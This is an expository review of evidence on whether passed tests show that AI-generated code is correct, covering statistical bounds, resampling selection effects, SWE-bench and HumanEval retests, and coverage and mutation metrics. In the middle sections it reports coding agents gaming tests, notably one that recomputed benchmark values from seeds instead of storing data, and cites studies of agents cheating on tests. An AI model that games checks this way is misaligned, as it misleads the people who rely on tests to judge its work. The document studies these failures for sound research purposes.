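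Böhme uses this figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug, assuming that any such input belongs to a new species. This assumption can fail if a species is defined only by the path an input takes through the program, because a line that millions of inputs have already executed may fail only on one special value. When the oracle can recognise the failure, the 3/k bound is simpler and often tighter. After 10 million clean runs, it puts the failure rate below three in 10 million. The species estimate is more useful for failures that the oracle can't recognise, because it indicates how often the program still does something that nobody has had a chance to examine.

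It also assumes that the fuzzer keeps drawing inputs from the same distribution, which most modern fuzzers don't do. They save any input that reaches new code and mutate it further, so the distribution shifts and counts from the early hours no longer apply to the next input. Böhme and colleagues later named this problem *adaptive bias*. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the fuzzer's inputs, which can be very different from those of real users.

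### What the formula assumes

The 3/e rule depends on drawing test inputs as they occur in real use. If the tester of the Java function draws n from 0 to 1,000, the function can pass any number of tests and still have a failure rate of 29% among users who need the whole range. Passing tests in normal operation is no evidence about a maintenance mode that was never switched on. If an attacker chooses the inputs, no fixed distribution describes real use. Amrollahi and colleagues note that a well-chosen test can be far more useful than a random one for a known kind of fault, but the formula doesn't measure that advantage.

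The runs must also be *independent*. Liu and colleagues timed each database for 30 seconds. Several designs had fixed size limits that they would reach only after the benchmark ended, and they would then stop with an error. Repeating the 30-second run a million times from a fresh start would never expose this, because every run ends before the limit. For a program that keeps state between operations, the proper unit of testing is a whole period of use, so a billion reads in one run may count as only one test of how the program behaves over time.

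The oracle also has to be right. If it detects only a random half of all failures, the tester needs twice as many tests for the same confidence. If it can't detect some kind of failure, like the oracle that checks a sorted list for order but not for missing elements, more tests won't reveal failures of that kind.

Finally, *the tests must not have influenced the choice of program*. The formula applies to a program that existed before the tester drew the inputs. When a language model writes the code, this assumption usually fails, because the model or its user tries again until a program passes.

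### Keeping the candidate that passes

Suppose a generator writes 100 programs, each with a different fault that affects one input in 10,000. Each program has about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 random tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A team that tests them all and keeps one that passes will almost certainly keep a faulty program, even though 30,000 passed tests on a single program would give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

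If the team knows how many candidates there were, it can correct for them with a fairly small increase in the number of tests. For 95% confidence that none of N bad candidates passes every test, each must have at most a 0.05/N chance of doing so, which raises the required number of tests from ln 20/e to ln(20N)/e. With 100 candidates this is about 76,000 tests instead of 30,000, and with a million candidates about 168,000.

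A generator that can read the tests may write a program to fit them, so the team has to allow for every program it could have written. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) showed that passed tests can still limit the failure rate if the program is short. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 1,000 bytes. Putting that number in place of N gives about 55 million tests for a failure rate of one in 10,000. With 95% confidence, no program of that length with a higher failure rate passes them all, however the generator found its program. A program of 1,000 bytes has no room to store 55 million answers. The argument requires inputs that are really random and a program that can't look up the answers elsewhere. Longer programs need more tests, and 100,000 bytes would take 5.5 billion.

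In practice, some candidates are correct, and tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, modelled a generator that keeps writing programs for a task until one passes its tests. They took their figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model of that year, on a set of short programming problems. The model wrote a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks, which made up 58% of the set, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accepted every correct program and rejected three-quarters of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results, in rounded percentages of all tasks:

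| Attempt that first passes | Correct program | False pass | False passes as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| Any later attempt | 4.4% | 7.3% | 62% |
| Total | 71.6% | 28.4% | 28% |

The tests are equally strict at every attempt, but hard tasks make up a growing share of those that remain. After two rejections, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and a program that then passes is more likely to be wrong than right. With unlimited attempts, the share of false passes among accepted programs rises from 16% to 28%. Resampling also produces more correct programs overall, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong one does. The team should stop after the second attempt if a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, and after the first if it does twice as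 much harm.

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect by letting models from 2024 and earlier try each problem up to 200 times, accepting programs that passed the benchmark's original tests, and then judging those programs with a much larger set of held-out tests. Weaker models produced false passes more often, some so often that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The size of the effect varied, and for some model families the false-pass rate rose only slowly. One familiar example came from Code Llama 7B, whose program for sorting a list of number words deleted the repeated ones. The original tests had no case that exposed the error.

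Those models are now obsolete, and newer ones fail less often on such problems. But the calculation applies to any model whenever tasks differ in difficulty and the tests sometimes accept wrong programs.

Developers often apply the same selection in training. They let a model attempt many problems, keep the answers that pass a check and train the next model on them. Stroebl and colleagues point out that any false passes then enter the training data as examples of correct work. Amrollahi and colleagues warn about training on test results, citing *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Such training rewards correct programs and false passes equally, so the share of false passes can grow even if the tests stay the same.

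### The database that recomputed its values

Recent coding agents often revise one program for hours, using the test results after each round. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* first reported a case that has since become a standard example. Liu and colleagues had built Jitskit, a system in which one agent plans a key-value store, another writes it, and others criticise and audit the result. The store was meant to handle as many requests per second as possible while passing correctness tests. In an early run, the system made no progress for about 12 rounds and then reported a roughly sixfold jump in speed. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, inspected the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values.

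The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent exploited this by writing a program that stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a test read it. In the researchers' standard workload, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 gigabytes, but the seeds take up only four, so all the data fitted in memory. Every value the program returned was correct, but it could not have returned arbitrary customer records, because 16 bytes can't encode every possible 100-byte value.

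Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells the story from a conference talk by Ion Stoica, one of the researchers. Lorica writes that the agent "had stopped storing data", which is slightly stronger than the original, where the program still stored the seeds.

The case shows that many passed tests can mean little when the assumptions fail. After a billion correct reads, the 3/e rule puts the failure rate below three in a billion for the benchmark's values, but with arbitrary values nearly every read would be wrong. The bound for short programs would not apply either, because it requires random inputs and the benchmark's inputs followed a formula.

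*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, attributes the failure to two gaps. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The researchers admit they had never thought to write that a store must store the values it receives. The *model gap* is the difference between test conditions and real use, which in this case arose because the test values were predictable. They add that a formal proof can't close either gap.

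The first half of this diagnosis is debatable. The example specification in the original paper requires a read to return the last value written, and fixes the size of the values but not their contents. If the early run used similar wording, the program violated its written specification, and no valid proof could have shown it correct for all 100-byte values. The tests would then be at fault, because they tried only values that followed a formula. But Krentsel and colleagues are right that a proof restricted to the benchmark's values would have succeeded.

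Other agents also sometimes satisfy tests without doing the task. Liu and colleagues gave their specifications to an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, without Jitskit's planner, critic or auditor. They describe four of the 18 configurations in which it did this. How often agents do this depends heavily on the circumstances. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) cites a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer then planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times, and it never copied the cheat. By the 3/e rule, 200 clean runs exclude only rates above about 1.5%, and only for that agent in that repository.

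### Hidden tests and opposing measures

The usual remedy is to hide some tests from the generator. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes this a rule for software that agents produce, and Lorica gives similar advice. If nobody has used the hidden inputs to choose or revise the program, the formula (1 − e)ᵏ applies unchanged. If the team reveals only whether each candidate passed and accepts the first that does, the correction for N candidates is enough. If the team reveals which inputs failed, the generator can fit its next program to them, and the team needs new inputs.

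Keeping the test values secret would not alone have exposed the database, because hidden values from the same benchmark would have followed the same formula and the program would have recomputed them too. Liu and colleagues recommend putting hidden randomness into the values, so that a program can return them only by storing them, and restarting the database during the test. They had a similar problem in another run, where a program depended on a regularity in the benchmark's keys. Jitskit's auditor added a test that shuffled the keys in a way the coding agent could not see. The program failed, and a replacement that did not rely on the regularity was 17% slower, which gives a measure of how much speed the shortcut had gained.

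*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) suggests combining opposing measures. Regehr's example is the rules compilers use to work out what they can safely assume about the result of each operation. A rule is sound if it never leads to a false assumption, and precise if it leads to as many true ones as possible. A model could satisfy the soundness check with a rule that assumes nothing, or get high precision by ignoring soundness. When Regehr gave Codex, a coding agent, tools for measuring both, it produced better rules than any he had seen in a real compiler. He believes that using both measures makes gaming them "difficult or impossible".

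That is plausible for Regehr's rules, because a tool could verify soundness instead of sampling it. Speed and correctness are also opposing measures, but the database program did well on both because the correctness tests used only predictable values. Opposing measures therefore work only if each one by itself is hard to satisfy in the wrong way. Regehr also knows of no good automatic measure for some qualities, such as a program's architecture, and he expects automated tools to miss some security faults.

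Even with better tests, some faults remained in Liu and colleagues' finished databases. One design silently discards a write if it has to search more than 64 places in its index, with a code comment that this "should be extremely rare". Leaving out the slow code for such cases makes a program faster, and the tests seldom or never reach them. The researchers suspect that richer testing may not be enough to catch faults of this kind and that some form of verification is likely to be necessary.

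## Experiments that retest code which had already passed

The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on what the code generator writes, so it cannot be calculated in advance. Researchers measure it by taking programs that a benchmark has accepted, judging them again by a stricter method and counting how many fail. The stricter method may be a larger test suite, a comparison with a human-written program for the same task, or a review by experts. If the second judgement is right, each program that fails it was a false pass. The count normally misses some false passes, because a wrong program can also get through the stricter check.

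### Eighty times as many tests

The best-known early experiment used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python tasks. Each task gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The benchmark had fewer than ten tests per task on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per task, and a program then altered these at random, for example by repeating an item in a list or adding 1 to a number. The oracle was a reference solution, whose output each answer had to match. For about half of the tasks they also wrote a precondition, so that no program would fail on an input it was never meant to handle.

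GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, passed the original tests on 88.4% of the tasks and the larger suite on 76.2%. It wrote one program for each task, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests, about one in seven, were wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues write that roughly a third of passing solutions failed the larger suite. That is too high, because the largest fall in any of the 26 models' scores was 28.9%, on a measure that allows 100 attempts at each task.

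In one false pass, ChatGPT was asked to write a program that returns the numbers two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Its program sorted the numbers but then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't keep its items in order. The original tests used lists such as 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, for which the program happened to return the numbers in order. When both lists were 6, 8, 1, it returned 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

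The choice of tests mattered more than their number. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced suite with 16 tests per task, almost as low as its score on the full suite. The most useful tests in the reduced suite were those that had already caught incorrect programs written by other models.

Liu, Xia and colleagues also rewrote all the reference solutions and compared them with the originals, 18 of which were faulty. One, meant to check dates, rejected the 31st of every month because it lacked a pair of brackets, and no original test caught this. If the larger suite had taken its expected outputs from that solution, it would have marked correct programs as wrong.

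### A bug that sorted lists hide

Later experiments used whole projects instead of small functions. SWE-bench, a benchmark published in 2023, gives a model an *issue*, a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, together with the project's code at the time. The model writes a *patch*, or changes to that code. The tests, which the model doesn't see, come from the developers who originally resolved the issue. At least one test must fail before the patch and pass after it, and others check that existing features still work. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers had looked for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

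One of the 12 projects is SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It has a function that returns the *derangements* of a list, the rearrangements in which no item stays in its original place. The function generated all rearrangements and was supposed to discard any that matched the given list at some position, but it compared them with the sorted version of the list instead. People had written this faulty code, and it passed SymPy's tests until somebody reported the bug as issue 18810. Amrollahi and colleagues use the bug as their main worked example.

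The mistake makes no difference when the given list is already sorted. For the list 0, 1, the function discards the ordering 0, 1, where nothing has moved, and returns 1, 0, the only derangement.

If the given list is 1, 0, the function compares each rearrangement with 0, 1. It therefore discards 0, 1, the only correct answer, and returns 1, 0, the original list unchanged.

Amrollahi and colleagues translated the filtering step into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and wrote a one-line rule that any candidate the filter accepts must differ from the given list at every position. The corrected code satisfies this rule for all lists, but the faulty code breaks it by accepting the candidate 1, 0 for the list 1, 0.

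The rule is deliberately partial because the researchers wanted it only to separate the faulty code from the fix. It restricts what the filter may accept but not what it may discard, so a filter that discards everything satisfies it. For the list 1, 0, the rule excludes the wrong answer that the faulty code returned but doesn't require the right answer that was missing. A full specification would need a second rule restricting what the filter may discard.

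A team could have found this bug without a proof. A property-based test could check the same rule on shuffled lists of three different numbers, and five of the six orders would expose the fault.

The same researchers describe a similar fault in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. One of its models should return a list of weights with one entry for each input variable. The code ran the result through a routine that removes every dimension of length 1. This worked with several variables, but with a single variable it also removed the dimension that made the result a list, and later code crashed. The example illustrates how such bugs survive, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose their six cases for clarity from about twenty attempts.

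### Patches that passed without fixing the bug

Researchers in automated program repair encountered false passes before language models existed. Earlier repair systems generated many candidate patches and kept one that passed the project's tests, and this kind of selection makes false passes more likely. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) credits two 2015 papers, by Qi and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, with observing that such patches can *overfit*, meaning that they pass the tests used to select them without fixing the bug. Repair researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it fixes the bug.

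*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), the first detailed check of SWE-bench, examined 251 accepted patches that GPT-4 had written through SWE-agent, a program that lets a model browse and edit a code base. Three of the researchers read each patch and independently compared it with the human fix. They judged that 78 patches (31%) had passed only because the tests were weak. Of these, 32 were wrong, 37 were incomplete and nine changed a different part of the code. Of the 112 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified, 22% had passed because of weak tests.

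For another 82 of the 251 patches, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. This makes the benchmark a poor measure of the model's ability, but a copied solution can still be correct, so these patches shouldn't count as false passes.

Comparing patches by eye is also unreliable. One patch that Aleithan and colleagues present as wrong changes a function that should go through a set in reverse order. They say the human fix reverses the whole dictionary that stores the set, while the model's patch reverses only its keys. But in Python, reversing a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described do the same thing.

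An input that makes a patch fail is stronger evidence than a reader's opinion of the code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and ran them on both the human fix and the accepted patches. Two of the researchers examined each case where the results differed. One task asked for a function that fits a curve through data with missing values. In the original test, the x and y values were missing at the same points, and one agent's patch passed. The patch stopped with an error when only an x value was missing.

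They found weak tests of this kind in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had passed those tasks with 584 patches, of which 92 (16%) were wrong. That rate covers only tasks known to have weak tests, so it can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The benchmark's program for reading test logs had also misread some test names, and correcting it exposed 79 more wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified.

### Different from the human fix

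A project's existing tests can catch some false passes. To check a patch, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they resolved the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's complete test suite on 877 accepted patches from three agents. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something that worked with the human fix.

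They then had a model write tests that would pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. The model found at least one such test for 260 patches (29.6%). One issue reported that SymPy could not create ordinary points when simplification was turned off, because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This allowed ordinary points, but also points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy should reject.

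A patch that behaves differently from the human fix can still be acceptable, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They were certain that 22 were wrong, judged four to be correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. They attribute this to vague issue descriptions, which often don't specify what the program should do in the cases where the two patches differ. Extrapolating from the certain errors alone, they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. The true figure could be much higher if many of the undecided patches were wrong, but whether they are wrong is undefined until somebody completes the specification.

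By far the largest retest covered 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. Yu, Cao and colleagues first had GPT-5 write tests for the lines of code connected with each human fix. They then had a model write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added a test to catch each one that also passed the new tests. The resulting suites rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%) and lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, they attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

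The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. When researchers searched harder, they found about twenty times as many false passes in the same benchmark.

Some of the growth may come from overly strict tests. One task involved changing how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The human fix converts the password to text first. The new test supplies a numeric password, and 25 accepted patches fail it because they leave out the conversion. The issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so it is debatable whether those patches are wrong. The researchers checked their new tests for such problems and corrected the tests for 53 tasks, which had required details specific to the human fix. Leaving out those 53 tasks entirely reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, which is still 15% of the total.

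### Suites that never tested the bug

Every SWE-bench task has at least one test that detects the reported problem. Many real bug fixes come without such a test, and then passing the existing tests can give almost no evidence that the bug was fixed. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and two smaller models on 212 small changes, mostly bug fixes, that developers had made to eight open-source C projects. For each change, the models received the old file, the name of the function and the developer's description of the change, and had one attempt each. The researchers ran the projects' tests where they could, and two PhD students inspected every patch.

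For FFmpeg, a large video and audio library, the test suite ran on 56 of GPT-4o's patches, and all of them passed. The inspectors judged 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 that passed were wrong. Eight of the 75 did not change the code. Across the seven projects that had tests, 124 of GPT-4o's patches passed, and at most 60 of those can have been correct.

The inspection wasn't perfect either. For the parser generator Bison, the students judged ten of GPT-4o's patches correct, but only five had passed the tests and only four changes had no test run available. At least one patch they judged correct must therefore have failed the tests or not compiled.

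More than half of GPT-4o's passes were false here, compared with about a fifth or less in most of the SWE-bench retests. Part of the difference is that GPT-4o is a weaker model, released in 2024, and had no chance to correct its mistakes. But the main reason is probably that the old suites could detect damage to existing features but had no test for the bug itself. A stronger model would write fewer wrong patches, but such a suite would be just as likely to accept each one.

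### What maintainers would accept

A project's *maintainers* normally decide whether a change enters it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

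To see how consistent such reviews are, METR (2026) included 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

The maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the issue, broke other code or was badly written. Only the first two reasons concern what the program does, so the rejection rate is not a rate of false passes. A patch that behaves correctly may still be hard to read or ignore the project's conventions, and tests of outputs cannot detect either fault. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

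The experiment was also stricter than ordinary work because the models couldn't revise a patch after the first review, whereas human developers usually do. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. But the review was more lenient in one respect, since the maintainers were asked to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, which they would normally require.

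### Tests that reject correct code

A benchmark can also fail a correct program. OpenAI's o3 model attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified 64 times and didn't consistently solve 138 of them. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of those 138 tasks for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%.

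In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that nobody had specified. One task was to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, use type labels when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the human developers happened to create. A patch without a function of that name fails before any test runs, even if it produces the right diagrams.

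In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three bugs in the same function with one change. The benchmark describes only one of the bugs but tests for all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. METR looked for the same error by having its maintainers review patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one issue. The sample was small and came from both stronger and weaker models. Weaker models' patches more often fail because they are wrong, which may explain why the maintainers found so few unfair rejections.

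A model can pass unfair tests because it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a setting of that name at about that time. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

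It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Many had overly strict tests or left requirements out of the description, but for 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete patches could pass. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's results page for the older benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

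One kind of error raises a model's score and the other lowers it, so the two may partly cancel out. That doesn't help a developer who has to decide whether to accept a single patch.

### Whether better tests would close the gap

If the second judgement doesn't reject correct code, a retest gives a lower bound on false passes for particular models on one benchmark, not a rate for software in general. SWE-bench covers only 12 Python projects, and two of them, Django and SymPy, account for 83% of the wrong patches that the new tests in *UTBoost* exposed in the Verified set. The newest models whose patches these studies retested date from 2025. A team's rate depends on its tests and its code generator, as the FFmpeg results show.

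Each retest also produced better tests, which benchmark designers can add, repeating the process whenever somebody finds a new kind of false pass. This needn't be expensive, since Yu, Cao and colleagues spent about five dollars on each task whose tests they strengthened. One could therefore argue that tests can become good enough for practical purposes, even if they never give a guarantee.

Amrollahi and colleagues, who want benchmarks to require proofs, agree that stronger tests close many practical gaps and that people should keep writing them. But they argue that any finite set of tests would still let some wrong program pass. Someone who needs only a low failure rate, not a guarantee, could still reasonably prefer better tests to proofs.

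A more practical difficulty is that the stronger suites depended on a solution known, or at least assumed, to be correct, which was the reference solution for HumanEval and the human fix for SWE-bench. Yu, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used without one. A developer who asks a model for new code has no such solution, so the methods that repaired the benchmarks can't simply be carried over to everyday work, where somebody has to supply the oracle in another way.

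Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests either. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 14.6 points on the easier Verified set.

Even if proofs were required, someone would still have to decide what the program should do. For the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify, a proof would first need a specification that settles the disputed cases. With that specification, a few tests might be enough to classify many of the patches, because the researchers already had inputs on which each patch and the human fix differed.

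## Experiments on how well test suites find faults in generated code

When developers have no reference solution or human fix to compare the code with, they often rely on tests that a model has just written. Coverage and mutation score commonly serve as evidence that such tests are thorough.

### What coverage and mutation score measure

This Python function forces a number into a range. It has five lines below its header:

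```python
def clamp(x, low, high):
    if x < low:
        return low
    if x > high:
        return high
    return x
```

*Line coverage* is the share of lines that a suite executes. The test clamp(5, 0, 10), which should return 5, runs both conditions and the last line, so it covers three of the five lines. *Branch coverage* is the share of condition outcomes that the suite produces. Each condition can be true or false, and this test produces two of the four outcomes. Adding clamp(−3, 0, 10) and clamp(12, 0, 10), which should return 0 and 10, raises both figures to 100%.

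Neither figure depends on the expected answers. If the tester deletes them and just calls the function three times, coverage is still 100%, but the suite can then detect only crashes.

*Mutation testing* does depend on them. A tool makes one small change to the program, runs the suite on the altered copy, or *mutant*, and records whether any test fails. It then repeats this with other changes. Five mutants of the function would give these results:

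| Change | Result with the three tests |
|---|---|
| "x < low" becomes "x > low" | Detected: clamp(5, 0, 10) returns 0 |
| "return high" becomes "return low" | Detected: clamp(12, 0, 10) returns 0 |
| "return x" becomes "return high" | Detected: clamp(5, 0, 10) returns 10 |
| "return low" becomes "return 0" | Missed: low is 0 in every test |
| "x > high" becomes "x >= high" | Undetectable: the function behaves exactly as before |

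The *mutation score* is the share of detectable mutants that the suite detects, here three out of four. Adding a fourth test, which checks that clamp(3, 5, 10) returns 5, raises the score to 100%.

Suppose the specification also requires an error message when low is greater than high. The function doesn't check for this, so clamp(5, 10, 0) returns 10 without an error message. All four tests still pass, and both scores are still 100% because a tool can't measure the coverage of a missing line or alter it.

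### Whether models make the mistakes that mutants imitate

In 1978 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward justified using such artificial faults with two assumptions about human programmers. The competent programmer hypothesis is that their programs are nearly correct. The *coupling effect* is that tests which catch simple faults also catch nearly all complex ones.

Code from early language models often violated the first assumption. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of generated solutions to easy and medium programming puzzles. In that study, 57% of the incorrect programs didn't properly implement the task at all, and another 19% needed changes in several places.

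Newer models are closer to competent programmers, but they leave out necessary checks. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) reports no faults in 45 valid solutions to small, well-specified algorithmic tasks. On eight other tasks, whose short requests left some rules unstated, 30 of 48 programs were faulty, and a typical fault was a missing check like the one in the clamp function. Adding a line or two would correct such a program, so the competent programmer hypothesis holds in a sense. But common mutations change or delete existing code, so a suite can catch every mutant and still have no test for the missing check.

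Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, examined the coupling effect on a much larger scale. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 233,300 programs for four sets of Python tasks. Half of the prompts were deliberately ambiguous or incomplete, to provoke more mistakes. Comparing the programs with reference solutions exposed 73,785 faulty ones. The researchers discarded the 43,272 that were easiest to expose and, from the rest, kept only the hardest to expose for each task and model, which left 6,066.

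They then built test suites from a pool of model-written tests by drawing tests at random and keeping each one that improved the chosen score, until the suite scored as well as the whole pool. A suite *triggers* a fault if at least one of its inputs makes the faulty program behave differently from the reference. On average, suites built for mutation score triggered 32% of the hard faults, those built for line coverage 33%, and those built for branch coverage 39%.

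Hamidi and colleagues conclude that artificial faults don't couple with the faults models make, and that models make a different kind of mistake from people. The results support the first conclusion for hard faults, but they don't establish the second. The final set included only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could expose, and the experiment had no human faults selected by the same rule. Such human faults might be just as hard to trigger.

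### Whether a high score predicts fault detection

Even if mutants don't resemble a model's faults, suites with higher mutation scores might still find more bugs. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) collected 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 methods from 17 Java projects. Each method had once contained a real bug, so they had both a faulty and a fixed version. They counted a bug as found if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

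When the models wrote tests from the fixed code, the models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also found more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and the correlation for mutation score was equally strong. Both figures rest on only 13 points, with two of the models counted twice, once with explicit reasoning and once without. Within a single model's output, correlations between coverage and bug detection were typically below 0.2. A team could therefore use the scores to choose a model for writing regression tests, which check whether later changes break working code, but the scores are much less useful for deciding whether a particular suite is good enough.

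When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, even between models. Developers are in this situation when they receive new code and want to know whether it works. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier evaluations of model-written tests and found that only one had given the models faulty code.

The strong correlations seem to contradict Hamidi and colleagues, who found hardly any difference between the criteria. One explanation is that their test writers worked from faulty code, and under that condition the two studies agree. Another is that Hamidi and colleagues compared suites that had all reached the highest possible score, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared models whose scores differed. If every suite has the same coverage, coverage can't predict which suite finds more faults.

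An overall score also doesn't show which behaviour the tests leave out. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. About 72% of the tests ran successfully and contained real checks. Those tests tried both values of a true-or-false input more than 93% of the time, but they tried an empty list or text in 39% of the cases where the input's type allowed one, a missing value ("null") in 35%, and a negative number in 24%.

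Tests were worse at finding faults in error handling. Shi and colleagues emptied the blocks of code that run after an error, one at a time, and the tests detected the change in only 10% of cases. A standard mutation tool would have missed much of this gap, because it created mutants for fewer than half of these blocks and for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error.

Not every one of these gaps in testing means there is a bug, because some functions are never meant to receive a null or a negative number. The researchers' tool also couldn't determine the value of 29% of the inputs, so the tests may have covered more cases than it recorded. But the pattern fits the missing checks that Haeri and Ghelichi found. If models fail to account for unusual inputs both when they write code and when they test it, their tests will be weakest where the code is most likely to be wrong.

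### Tests that confirm the bug

A test suite can trigger a fault, by running the program on an input that produces a wrong result, and still accept that result. In Hamidi and colleagues' experiment, the suites triggered about a third of the hard faults but detected only 1 to 2%. In nearly all the other cases where a suite triggered a fault, the test either expected the wrong result or didn't check it.

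Zhao and colleagues describe a Java library method that should compare two pieces of text by their contents, even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returned "false" for two copies of "abc" stored in different ways. A model given the correct code wrote a test for this input with the expected result "true". When the same model was given the faulty code and the same instructions, it chose the same input but set the expected result to "false". This second test covers the faulty line and passes, and it would fail if somebody later fixed the bug.

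Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given buggy code still wrote some tests that exposed the bug, although far fewer than when they were given correct code. Those tests are lost if the tool that manages them keeps only passing tests. Suppose a model writes ten tests for a faulty function and two fail, one because the model worked out the expected answer wrongly and the other because it exposed the bug. The tool will discard both, and the developer will see eight passing tests and no sign of a problem.

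Mutation testing makes this worse, because it has to start from a suite that passes. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not calculate mutation scores for tests written from faulty code, since removing the failing tests would have discarded the ones that exposed the bug. Shi and colleagues assumed the original functions were correct and excluded 623 tests, about 4% of the total, whose expected answers differed from the functions' output. Most of these tests were probably wrong, but some may have been right if any of the functions contained a bug.

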